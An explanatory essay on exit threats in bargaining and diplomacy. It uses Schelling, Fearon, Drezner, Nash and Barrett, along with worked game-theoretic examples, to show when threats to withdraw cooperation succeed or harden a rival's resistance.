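# Threats to withdraw cooperation: when they change a rival's behaviour and when they harden it

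## What is a threat to withdraw cooperation, and what decides how the target responds?

A threat to withdraw cooperation, or exit threat, is a statement by one party (the threatener) that it will leave or suspend an arrangement unless the other party (the target) changes its conduct. A government might threaten to leave a treaty, a company to suspend a supply contract, or a group of employees to quit their jobs.

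President Truman threatened to withdraw cooperation from an ally in June 1945. French troops under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley, a province in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and the French announced that they would treat any effort to dislodge them as a hostile act. After arguing with them failed, Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and the threat worked. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), explains that Truman chose this method because expelling an ally by force would have badly damaged Allied unity, while stopping its supplies put pressure on it without quite provoking an armed response.

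Most threats to withdraw cooperation follow the sequence that Drezner (2003) sets out for economic sanctions in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*. One side threatens to interrupt an exchange unless the other meets a specific demand. The target then complies or refuses. If it refuses, the threatener must either back down or carry out the threat, and carrying it out usually leaves both sides worse off.

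Several other acts resemble an exit threat, including a threat to attack. An attack would leave the target worse off than if the two parties had no dealings at all, whereas an exit would leave it with its outside option, meaning whatever it can get without the arrangement. The two threats are harder to tell apart when the target has no decent outside option. Schelling's own comparison is with a landlord who turns off the water and electricity instead of throwing the tenant out. The landlord is only withholding services, but the tenant may not care much about that distinction.

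A warning describes a consequence that the speaker did not create to get its way. A supplier gives a warning when it tells a customer that the current price will bankrupt the supplier. It makes a threat when it could carry on at that price but says it will stop deliveries unless the customer pays more. Scott Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* argues that a believable bluff about harm the speaker would cause is probably a worse wrong, and a different kind of wrong, than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source. The argument is about ethics, but targets who share this intuition may resent a threat more than a warning of the same loss.

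In a bluff, the threatener does not intend to leave. The target usually cannot tell a bluff from a sincere threat when it hears one, and even a sincere threat may not be carried out, because governments sometimes change their minds. The target's response depends on the threat's credibility, which is how strongly the target believes the threatener will carry it out if refused. Finally, a party may leave without demanding anything, which can hurt the other side a good deal but gives it nothing to comply with.

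### Compellence and deterrence

Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which uses threats to stop someone from starting something, from compellence, a word he coined for using threats to make someone change what they are doing. In 1964 the United States used an exit threat to deter Turkey from invading Cyprus by threatening to suspend economic aid, a case that Fearon (2002) discusses in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*. Truman's message to de Gaulle was an exit threat meant to compel, since the French were already in the valley and would have to leave to comply.

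Compelling is generally harder than deterring because of timing and clarity. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, because the target has to make the first move. A compellent threat needs a deadline, or the target can put off complying forever. The deadline must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand for now. The threatener often has to start the punishment and continue it until the target acts, so it must choose a punishment it can bear for that long. This matters particularly for exit threats, because the threatener also gives up its own share of the cooperation.

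The demand also tends to be less clear. Schelling notes that "Do nothing" is simple, while "Go back" does not specify how far, and "Cooperate" is open-ended. If the target cannot tell how much would satisfy the threatener, it cannot be sure that complying will end the demands.

Schelling therefore insists that every coercive threat needs a matching assurance. The target must believe that if it complies, the threatener will keep cooperating and demand no more. In deterrence, each day that the target holds back and nothing happens helps confirm this assurance. In compellence, the target has to take the threatener's word that one concession will not lead to a demand for another. A long record of keeping one's word helps, but a threatener may not have one.

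### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what customers and members do when a firm or an institution gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. An exit threat combines the two. It is a complaint from someone who has not yet left, and it carries weight because they could leave.

Easier exit does not always give the complaint more weight. Hirschman worried that the members who care most about quality would leave first, and that fewer people willing to argue would remain. *Taking Voice Seriously*, an essay that looks back on the book after fifty years, proposes that leaders respond more to dissatisfaction when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all than when leaving is possible but difficult. Members who cannot leave have reason to organise and to make plain what needs to change.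 A threatener with a moderately good outside option may therefore have less influence than the quality of that option suggests, particularly if it is a group whose members can leave one at a time.

### A game from which both sides gain

An exit threat has force only if the target gains from the arrangement, and it costs the threatener something only if the threatener gains too. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small model of such a situation. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. In the one-shot version, two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used numbers, the payoffs are as follows, the row player's first:

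| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, though both would have preferred 3 each.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also describes an "optional" version in which either player can opt out, giving both a payoff between 1 and 3. Suppose that payoff is 2, and the threatener sees the target's move before choosing its own. The threatener announces that it will leave unless the target cooperates. This threat is credible, because against a defector the threatener gets 2 by leaving, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. But if the target cooperates, the threatener does best by defecting, which gives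 it 5 and the target 0. The target would get 2 by refusing and letting the threatener leave. So it refuses even though it believes the threat, because in a single round it has no assurance that the threatener will cooperate in return.

### The target's choice

In an earlier chapter of the same book, Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, gives the conditions for coercion in words. What the threatener wants must cost the target less than the threatened pain, and the target must be able to avoid the pain by complying. A little arithmetic makes it easier to see how these conditions interact. Five quantities are enough:

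- *h* is the target's loss if the threatener leaves.
- *p* is the chance that the threatener leaves if the target refuses.
- *q* is the chance that the threatener leaves anyway, or makes new demands, if the target complies.
- *c* is the cost of doing what the threatener asks.
- *r* is the added cost of being seen to yield.

A target that refuses can expect to lose *p* × *h*. A target that complies pays *c* and *r*, and still expects to lose *q* × *h*. Complying is the better choice when

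(*p* − *q*) × *h* > *c* + *r*

Suppose a target would lose 100 if the threatener left. It puts the chance of departure at 0.6 if it refuses and 0.1 if it complies, and it would lose 40 by complying. Refusing therefore adds 0.5 × 100, or 50, to its expected loss from departure. This is more than 40, so the target complies. Now suppose the threatener makes the same demand as a public ultimatum. The target would lose just as much from departure, but complying would also damage its reputation, a further loss of 15. Its total loss from complying is now 55, so it refuses.

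The threatener could repair this by asking for less, so that the cost of complying fell below 35. It could also reduce the chance of further trouble after compliance to below 0.05, or raise the target's estimate of the chance of departure above 0.65. Going public may itself raise that estimate, because a threatener who has issued an ultimatum in front of others will find it awkward to stay after a refusal. If the ultimatum raised *p* from 0.6 to 0.7, the left side would be 60 and the target would comply. Whether publicity helps therefore depends on which of the two quantities it changes more.

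The subtraction on the left side matters most when *p* and *q* are close. A target that thinks the threatener will leave regardless has no reason to comply, however much the departure would hurt. The optional game above is an extreme case because the target expects bad treatment whatever it chooses.

The inequality is useful for sorting the reasons why a threat worked or failed, and for checking whether an explanation has left one out. No government or company knows the numbers in it for its rival, and few could state their own. The inequality also simplifies by treating a new demand as just as damaging as a departure, and a cabinet or a board as one person comparing losses.

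### Three forms of hardening

A target hardens when it responds to a threat by moving further from the demand, rather than just refusing and carrying on as before. Hardening takes three forms.

One response is to refuse more firmly. The target commits itself further to the disputed conduct, for instance by publicly vowing never to give way, which makes any later concession harder. The French did something close to this in 1945 when they declared that they would treat an attempt to dislodge them as hostile, although they did so before Truman made his threat.

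The target may also retaliate by harming the threatener, perhaps by suspending cooperation on an unrelated matter. This does not make the original demand any easier to meet. The target may hope that the threatener will reconsider, or it may simply be angry.

The third is an effort to need the threatener less. The target looks for another supplier, trains its own staff or finds new allies, all of which lower *h*. If the loss in the example fell from 100 to 70, the left side would drop to 35 and the target would turn down even the private demand it used to accept. This form is easy to miss because a target can comply first and look for a replacement afterwards, so the same threat may fail the next time.

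### Why success rates are hard to read

A selection effect makes it hard to judge how well such threats work by counting successes in past cases. The threats that researchers can observe are not a random sample of all threats, or of all the situations in which someone could have made one.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 100 targets face the same threat, that the left side of the inequality is 50 for all of them, and that they differ only in how much they would lose by complying. Sixty would lose less than 50, and they comply after a private warning. The other 40 would lose more and refuse, so the threatener publicly withdraws cooperation. The threat has succeeded 60 times out of 100, but a historian who knows only about the public withdrawals records 40 cases and no successes.

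Research on economic sanctions seems to suffer from this problem. Drezner cites a survey by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott that put the success rate of sanctions from 1900 to 1990 at 34 percent, and a reassessment of the same data by Robert Pape that put it at 5 percent. But only five of the survey's 116 cases ended at the threat stage, and Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott rated four of those five as complete successes. Drezner argues that a target which would rather concede than bear the sanctions has every reason to concede before they begin. Lacy and Niou use a formal model to reach the same conclusion, that the sanctions governments impose are mostly those that were unlikely to work.

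Drezner tested the idea on American threats of sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection, where the threat stage is easier to see. Many of those disputes ended before the United States imposed anything, and these brought significantly larger concessions than the disputes in which it imposed sanctions. Some scholars object that such disputes differ from security conflicts, where the stakes are higher and military force is an option. Drezner replies that most demands in the security cases were modest too, and that several statistical studies had found no sign that military threats made sanctions more effective. His results are good evidence that counting only imposed sanctions understates how effective threats are, but weaker evidence about demands that affect a state's survival.

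Fearon found a stranger version of the problem in research on military deterrence. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend another country against attack, and counted 34 of them, almost 60 percent, as successes. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases, excluded most of them because they doubted that one side or the other had been serious, and found almost no successes. The only robust one was the American threat to Turkey in 1964, which Huth and Russett would not count because it concerned aid, not military force.

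The two teams thought they disagreed about how to read history. Fearon's explanation is that a state decides whether to start a crisis partly by judging how likely the defender is to fight. If the defender already looks resolute, only a strongly motivated challenger will go ahead, and it will be hard to stop with another threat. So among the crises that do occur, the most credible threats can fail most often, even if credibility prevents many other crises from starting. Lebow and Stein kept only the cases with serious threats, which in effect selected the hardest ones.

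The same reasoning applies to exit threats. A partner known to be ready to leave will mostly face misconduct from those who have already decided they can do without it, so its recorded threats will look ineffective. But researchers cannot simply adjust every observed success rate upwards. Drezner notes that threateners also like to keep quiet about threats they backed down from, so those failures go uncounted.

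## When does the target believe that the threatener will leave?

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, run a joint project that earns each of them 50 a year. Alder asks for a change that would move 10 of Birch's earnings to Alder, and says that it will leave if Birch refuses. Outside the project, Alder could earn 20 and Birch 10. The possible outcomes are:

| Birch's answer | Alder's next step | Alder earns | Birch earns |
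|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Stays | 60 | 40 |
| Refuses | Stays | 50 | 50 |
| Refuses | Leaves | 20 | 10 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first. Once Birch has refused, Alder can earn 50 by staying or 20 by leaving, so it will stay. Birch can see this in advance, so it expects 50 if it refuses and 40 if it agrees, and it refuses. Alder's departure would cost Birch 40, four times what Alder is asking for, but Birch has no reason to expect it. In the rule (*p* − *q*) × *h* > *c* + *r*, *p* is zero, so the size of *h* makes no difference.

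Alder would not want to leave if Birch refused to comply, but its threat can still look sound to someone who reads the game forwards. If Birch believed the threat, it would comply, Alder would never have to leave, and neither could have done better by changing its own plan alone. Their plans would therefore form a Nash equilibrium, the usual standard for a stable outcome. A stricter standard, subgame perfection, rules this equilibrium out because it requires each player's plan to be the best available at every point where that player might have to act, including points the player hopes never to reach.

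Now suppose that Birch's conduct has been driving away Alder's other customers, so that Alder earns only 10 if it stays after a refusal. Alder would then do better to leave and earn 20, which makes its threat believable. Birch complies because it would rather have 40 than 10.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) distinguishes two kinds of threat. In the first, the threatener only tells the other side about incentives it already has, as when a shop says it will cut its prices if a competitor does. In the second, the threatener would have no incentive to carry out the threat, either before a refusal or after it, so words alone are not enough to make it believable. Leaving can be worth the loss if the two sides will deal with each other for years and it improves the partner's later conduct. But the target still has to ask what the threatener would lose by leaving, whether the arrangement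 is a joint project or an agreement to slow down AI development.

### The outside option principle

Alder's demand was fixed, but parties often haggle over how to share the gains from working together. In the standard strategic model of bargaining, merely having an outside option often does not improve a party's share.

In that model, two sides divide 100 by taking turns to make offers, and each round of delay makes the money worth slightly less to them. A proposer has to offer just enough to stop the other side from waiting for its own turn. If both value the next round's money at 90 percent of this round's (a discount factor of 0.9), the side that proposes first gets about 53. As the two become more patient, the split approaches 50 each.

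If two sides would otherwise split 100 equally, giving one of them an outside option worth 30 doesn't change the split. The holder would have to give up 50 to get 30, and the other side knows that it won't. If the option is worth 60, the holder would leave if offered only 50. The other side then has to offer 60, which leaves it with 40 instead of the nothing it would get if the holder left. It doesn't have to offer noticeably more, because a holder who can get 60 by staying has no reason to leave.

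A rival prediction is that the two sides split the difference. Each receives the value of its outside option, and they share the remainder equally. The side whose option is worth 30 would get 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65.

| Value of the outside option | Holder's share if only believable exits count | Holder's share if the sides split the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
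| 60 | 60 | 80 |

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the deals people reached in a bargaining experiment with both predictions. They thought economists had been naive to treat outside options as the payoffs from disagreement, the assumption that produces the second column of shares. The prediction that an outside option is irrelevant unless its holder would actually go elsewhere performed well. An option like the 30 above provides the clearest test, because it should change nothing under one theory and bring a large gain under the other.

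In a later study, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the discount factors, the outside options, the chance that the game would end early, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the players often failed to get all they could have got between them. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a bigger difference between two situations, behaviour tended to differ more. So the principle seems to predict fairly well which way an outside option pushes a bargain, but it poorly predicts exactly where the bargain will end up.

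An outside option can even harm its holder. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values the good. A buyer who values it little can normally show this by responding slowly. If the seller can walk away and sell on the open market, that buyer can't delay as much. Buyers who value the good highly then no longer always accept the seller's offer immediately, and the seller is worse off.

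A threatener that visibly prepares to leave may gain credibility but lose the target's goodwill. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which a seller could invest in an outside option to improve his bargaining position. The investment would pay if buyers cared only about money, but Morita and Servátka expected that buyers might see it as opportunistic and feel less goodwill towards the seller. Their results broadly supported this.

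### When both sides can bind themselves

The outside option principle assumes that the threatener can change its mind after a refusal. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) considered threats that are binding. Each side first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if the two fail to agree. Each then states how much it wants. If the demands are compatible, both sides get what they asked for. Otherwise, both threats take effect. In an earlier version for the RAND Corporation, Nash (1950) had already described two routes to a solution. One is to list general properties that a reasonable solution should have and show that only one outcome has them all. The other is to model the negotiation as a game played step by step.

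When the sides are dividing 100 in money, the result is simple. If one side would get *a* and the other *b* after both carried out their threats, the first side's share of the agreement is

50 + (*a* − *b*) / 2

Suppose two sides are dividing 100, and an ordinary breakdown would leave each with 20. They split the 100 equally. Then one side finds a harsher way to leave, which would give it only 10 but leave the other with −10. Compared with an ordinary breakdown, the threatener would be 10 worse off and the target 30 worse off. If the threatener can bind itself to leaving this way, it gains half the difference between those losses, and its share rises from 50 to 60. A threat that hurt both sides equally would gain nothing, and one that hurt the threatener more would reduce its share. The other side will look for a threat of its own on the same basis.

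This also explains the 65. A party with an outside option of 30, facing a partner with none, gets 50 + 30/2 = 65 if it has already bound itself to leave, but only 50 if it can still choose to stay.

Nash's account left open which pair of demands the two sides would settle on. Many pairs add up to 100, and once the sides had settled on one, neither would want to change its demand alone. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, worked out a way of choosing among these pairs that Nash had suggested but not pursued. They then applied similar reasoning to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's original model, where the players interact only once.

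The outside option principle fits a party that makes a single decision to leave and is free to stay until the last moment. Examples include an employee with another job offer, a customer with a second supplier, and most governments considering leaving a treaty. Nash's account fits better when a party has already handed the decision to a law, a contract or a body that will not reconsider. It also fits disputes where the damage builds up during the talks. A union whose members draw strike pay can hold out longer than one whose members have nothing to live on, even if none of them would take another job. For the same reason, a partner that earns something elsewhere while it suspends cooperation can gain from that alternative even if it is too poor to justify leaving for good.

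Few threateners are bound in the way that Nash assumed. No court will force a government to leave a treaty because it threatened to. A threatener that would lose by leaving must therefore bind itself, or convince the target that it would lose less than it appears to.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Schelling's example of binding oneself is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so proves nothing, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller understands this, she can take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

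In the first version of the game, Alder could similarly sign a contract to pay a third party 40 if it stays without getting the change it asked for. Staying after a refusal would then be worth 10 to Alder, less than the 20 it would get by leaving. Birch would believe the threat and comply, and Alder would pay nothing.

The seller could undermine such a contract by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and adding that she will otherwise sell at $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. Schelling concludes that such a contract mostly moves the negotiation to someone the buyer hopes will be harder to reach or less willing to give way.

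In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) calls this kind of device tying hands, because leaders are penalised only if they fail to follow through. The alternative is sinking costs, which means spending money before the outcome is known, for example on mobilising troops. That money is gone whatever happens next, so spending it gives the threatener no new reason to leave and can only show the target what sort of threatener it faces.

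Suppose Birch doesn't know whether Alder would earn 50 or 10 by staying after a refusal. If Alder would still earn 50, it gains only 10 from Birch's compliance. If Alder would earn only 10, it would leave for 20 instead, so it gains 40 from compliance. If Alder openly spends 15 on preparing to leave, Birch can infer that Alder would earn only 10 by staying, because spending 15 to gain 10 would not be worthwhile. Birch could not infer this if Alder stood to gain 40 in both cases.

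Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes tying hands as commitment and sinking costs as signalling, and says that scholars often confused the two before Fearon separated them. But a single act can do both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that a state pays for mobilising whatever happens, but that mobilising also improves its chance of winning a war. In Fearon's models leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but bluffing became possible when Slantchev combined the two effects in one model. The closest equivalent for an exit threat is a company building its own replacement for a partner's service. This costs money and makes leaving more attractive, but the partner cannot take it as proof that the company intends to leave.

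### Delegation and notice periods

A threatener can also give the decision to someone who is less likely to relent. Schelling notes that American negotiators may struggle to hold a position if their foreign partners think the Americans would rather concede than end the talks. If a law fixes the American position, and Congress will clearly not meet in time to change it, the negotiators cannot concede. The same could hold for a company whose board has ordered its managers to leave a partnership by a certain date unless the partner meets stated terms.

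A threat may be easier to believe when it comes from an agent that has its own reasons to carry it out. A driver who threatens to sue over a minor accident may not seem serious, because a lawsuit costs more than it is worth to him. His insurance company is more believable because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Union leaders sometimes make their own threats more believable by stirring up their members before wage talks. They can then truthfully tell the employer that they would lose their positions if they accepted less than they demanded.

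Giving formal notice makes a threat to leave more serious than a speech does, but it commits the threatener only partly. Many treaties and contracts allow a party to leave only some months or years after it gives notice. Once it has given notice, it will leave unless it acts to stay, and the target has a deadline. The commitment is weaker if the party can easily withdraw its notice. A member of the European Union that gives notice under Article 50 normally leaves after two years, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the member may revoke its notice unilaterally before then. A long notice period also gives the target time to find a replacement.

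### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

Of the ways to make a threat to leave credible, political scientists have argued most about making it publicly. A leader who says in public that the country will leave, and then stays, may look weak or incompetent to voters. This penalty, called an audience cost, gives the leader a reason to carry out the threat even without a contract.

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, gave the idea its standard form. He models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation continues, so a leader who doesn't mean to fight wants to get out early, and one who stays in reveals something about their intentions. The growing penalty can also create resolve, because a leader who was unwilling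 to fight at the start may come to prefer fighting to humiliation. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most, since their leaders answer to voters.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for this process in crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of it. Leaders rarely made the clear, binding threats that the theory requires. They preferred warnings of unspecified "grave consequences", which left them a way out. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than about whether their leader had been consistent. They also cared about national honour, whether or not the leader had made a threat. Authoritarian governments that received threats seldom reasoned about democratic voters as the theory supposes.

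The best evidence for the theory would be a public that opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished the leader for not following through. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which had the clearest ultimatum among their cases, the public did not punish the leader who backed down. They also reinterpret the Fashoda dispute with France in 1898, an example used by Kenneth Schultz, who defends the theory. The British government published its uncompromising diplomatic letters during the dispute, which seemed to leave it no room to retreat. But they argue that the prime minister could not have backed down even before publishing them, because the public was furious about French advances on the Nile and hard-liners in the cabinet were pressing him.

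Schultz argues that a selection effect can explain the lack of cases. Leaders who fear the penalty for backing down avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the penalty can be powerful and still almost never appear. Snyder and Borghard accept that this effect matters but think Schultz's reply goes too far. The theory requires leaders to take a real risk of punishment, and leaders do sometimes abandon threats publicly.

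Defenders can also point to experiments in which Michael Tomz asked people about invented crises. He found that they disapproved of leaders who made threats and did not follow through, even after he took their views on the policy into account. Many gave inconsistency or lost credibility as the reason. Snyder and Borghard doubt that this tells us much about real politics, because a survey draws attention to the broken threat in a way that news coverage may not. In a similar survey by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, people disapproved far less when the president could point to new information that made backing down look prudent.

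The surveys are good evidence that people mind empty threats at least a little, but the historical cases suggest that other concerns usually far outweigh this one. Almost all of this evidence is about war, and threats to leave may work somewhat differently. Critics can more easily show that a government backed down if it promised to quit a treaty by a certain date than if it only warned of grave consequences. But if most voters never wanted to leave, they may be relieved when the government stays, and a target that reads the polls will know this.

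### Leaving the exit partly to chance

A threatener usually has to say that it will act. If it says only that it may act, it admits that it still has a choice, and the target can guess that the threatener will choose the course less painful to itself. Schelling (1980) describes an exception in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A threat that something may happen can be believable if the threatener does not fully control whether it happens. His main example was a limited war between nuclear powers, which might grow into a general war that neither government had decided to start.

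A small risk that the threatener will leave is sometimes enough to make a target comply. Suppose the target gains 1 if it refuses and the threatener stays, loses 4 if it refuses and the threatener leaves, and gets 0 if it complies. If the chance of departure is p, refusing yields 1 − 5p on average, so the target does better by complying when that chance is above one in five.

A threatener that isn't sure its threat will work has good reason to keep the risk of leaving low. Suppose it gains 1 if the target complies, gets 0 if the target refuses and it stays, and loses 10 if it leaves. Suppose also that the threat has a 20 percent chance of failing whatever its size, perhaps because the threatener has misjudged the target. Threatening certain departure is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening a 25 percent chance of departure is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.25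 × 10, or 0.3, which is better than making no threat.

It is difficult to create a risk that is real but limited. Schelling imagines a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up and says they may both die unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe this until the car is going dangerously fast, so the driver has to accept some risk before the hitchhiker has time to comply. A partner that suspends joint work for a few weeks takes a similar risk, because key staff may find other jobs in that time and the project may collapse even though both sides wanted to save it.

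A government can make it uncertain whether it will leave by putting its continued membership to a vote that it might lose. Even if the vote favours staying, the target may still worry about the next one. Schelling compares this to Russian roulette, where surviving one turn doesn't show that the game was safe.

### The price of being believed

All of these devices make it harder for the threatener to stay, which causes trouble when the target offers a compromise. Suppose Birch offers Alder half of what it asked for, so that Alder would earn 55 and Birch 45. Without its contract, Alder would accept. With the contract, it must pay 40 unless it gets the whole change, so accepting would leave it with 15. It can get 20 by leaving, so it leaves, and Birch ends up with 10. Alder could have written the contract to allow for half the change, but then Birch would have had no reason to offer more than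 half.

The danger is greater if the target can also bind itself. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter, each able to make an offer that becomes final on signing. The buyer may sign for $16,000 while the seller's letter, signed for $19,000, is already in the post. Both would have preferred any price in between to no sale, but neither can now accept one. In Fearon's model of a public crisis, a war can similarly begin because both leaders became unable to back down before either had learned how determined the other was. Parties that foresee this may agree to negotiate in secret, which protects them from deadlock but also prevents them from using publicity to commit themselves.

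Threateners often want a way out for this reason, and a sensible target may help them find one. A union that has publicly refused to take less than $2 an hour might settle for a lower wage plus benefits that are hard to express as an hourly rate. Its leaders can then say they kept their word. But an employer who expects the union to accept such a deal has less reason to believe it will strike for the full $2.

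## Can the prospect of exit keep a partner cooperating over time?

When two parties deal with each other only once, a party that would lose by leaving has to commit itself to carrying out its threat to leave before the other will believe it. Partners who expect to deal with each other for years may keep cooperating without either making an explicit threat, because cheating now can lose them the benefits of cooperating later.

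The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The target earns R in each round when both sides cooperate, and T in a round when it cheats a cooperating partner. The partner then leaves for good, and the target earns its outside option, w, in every later round. With the payoffs used earlier, R is 3 and T is 5. The target's discount factor, δ, can reflect impatience, as in the bargaining model, or the chance of another round. Someone who values present and future money equally, but sees a 20 percent chance that the relationship will end after each round, acts as if δ were 0.8.

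A target that always cooperates earns R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A target that cheats earns T once and w from then on. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δw/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − w)

| Target's earnings per round after the break (w) | Lowest δ at which it cooperates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
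| 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 2/2 = 1 |

The threat of exit is weaker the better the target would do alone. A target that would earn nothing alone will cooperate even if it values the next round at less than half of this one. But a target that could earn 3 alone loses nothing when its partner leaves, so the prospect of exit cannot restrain it, however patient it is.

This is the rule (*p* − *q*) × *h* > *c* + *r* applied to repeated rounds. What the target gives up by complying, *c*, is the 2 it would have gained by cheating. What it loses if the partner leaves, *h*, is the discounted total of the difference between R and w over all later rounds. The formula assumes that the partner always leaves if the target cheats and never leaves otherwise. If the partner noticed the cheating and left only half the time, the threshold for w = 1 would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

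The model also requires that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both sides knew, they would cheat in that round and, by backward induction, in every round before it. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that this argument fails when there is no final round.

### Why both sides may prefer to forgive

The calculation assumes that the partner really leaves. If each side expects the other to cheat in every round from then on, they would earn only 1 each by staying, so a partner with a better outside option would go. But the two could also talk, agree to put the incident behind them, and return to earning 3 each, which both would prefer to a break. A target that foresees this conversation will expect to be forgiven and to lose nothing by cheating.

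A punishment is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not agree to cancel it when the time came to carry it out. In the usual formal version, the plan must have no stage at which both sides would rather move to another stage of the same plan. The punishment therefore cannot harm both players. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) places this constraint on its general theorem about sustaining cooperation. Permanent exit usually fails this test because it also harms the party threatening to leave.

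Shortening the punishment does not solve the problem by itself. If both sides suspend cooperation for two rounds and earn 1 in each, they would both still rather skip the suspension. So the wronged side has to gain from the punishment. Suppose a target that has cheated must cooperate for one round while its partner defects, and then both resume cooperating. In that round the target earns 0 and the partner earns 5. The partner would not want to skip this round, because it would then earn only 3. The target accepts the punishment because that is the only way to restore cooperation.

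If the target cheats, it gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, so it cooperates if 3δ is at least 2, or δ is at least 0.67. Under permanent exit with w = 1, the threshold was 0.5. This punishment is more believable but milder, so it only works on a more patient target. Requiring two rounds of amends lowers the threshold to about 0.58. Requiring a third raises it to about 0.69, because a less patient target would rather stay out than go through three rounds of amends to return.

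*Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Van Damme, 1989) showed that patient players can sustain cooperation with punishments of this kind, and Farrell and Maskin extended the result to other games. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) showed that in almost any two-person game, sufficiently patient players have a plan that passes the test and wastes none of the possible gains. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) later corrected a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs. The new proof needs slightly more demanding conditions.

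This suggests that a threatener should suspend cooperation on stated terms instead of ending it, and ask for something it values as a condition of resuming. A supplier whose customer has broken their contract might demand payment in advance for the next few orders. The supplier then has no reason to waive the penalty, and the customer knows what it must do to restore the relationship.

### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

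No court can force a government to stay in an environmental treaty, so the treaty has to make staying worthwhile. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied when a treaty can do this. It is hard because members who respond to one country's departure by leaving too, or by polluting more, also harm themselves.

Suppose ten countries can each cut their pollution at a cost of 5, and each cut is worth 2 to every country, including the one that makes it. If all ten cut, each is 15 better off. A country that leaves saves 5 and loses only 2, provided the other nine carry on. The nine could threaten to stop cutting, but each would give up a gain of 13, so the threat is hard to believe. The same is true when eight remain, or seven. Only in a group of three does every member have a reason to stay. If one left, the other two would each be paying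 5 for a benefit of 4, so they really would stop, and the country that left would be worse off.

Now suppose each cut is worth only 0.6 to each country. Nine countries can sustain a treaty, because if one left, the other eight would no longer find cutting worthwhile. But even if all ten took part, each would gain only 1. Barrett concluded more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can attract many members when there is little to gain from cooperation, but only a few when there is a lot. He found much the same when he modelled the treaty as a repeated game and required the punishments to be renegotiation-proof.

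The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, seems to contradict this. It promised large gains, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett gives much of the credit to its trade measures. Members had to stop importing the restricted chemicals from countries outside the treaty. The treaty also restricted exports to those countries and trade with them in some products containing the chemicals.

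In the formula, the trade measures reduced w, since a country outside the treaty lost markets and supplies. They were also easier to believe than a threat to resume using the chemicals, because members had their own reasons to restrict trade with outsiders. Doing so stopped production from moving abroad and protected their firms from competitors that did not have to follow the rules. The more countries joined, the more trade an outsider stood to lose.

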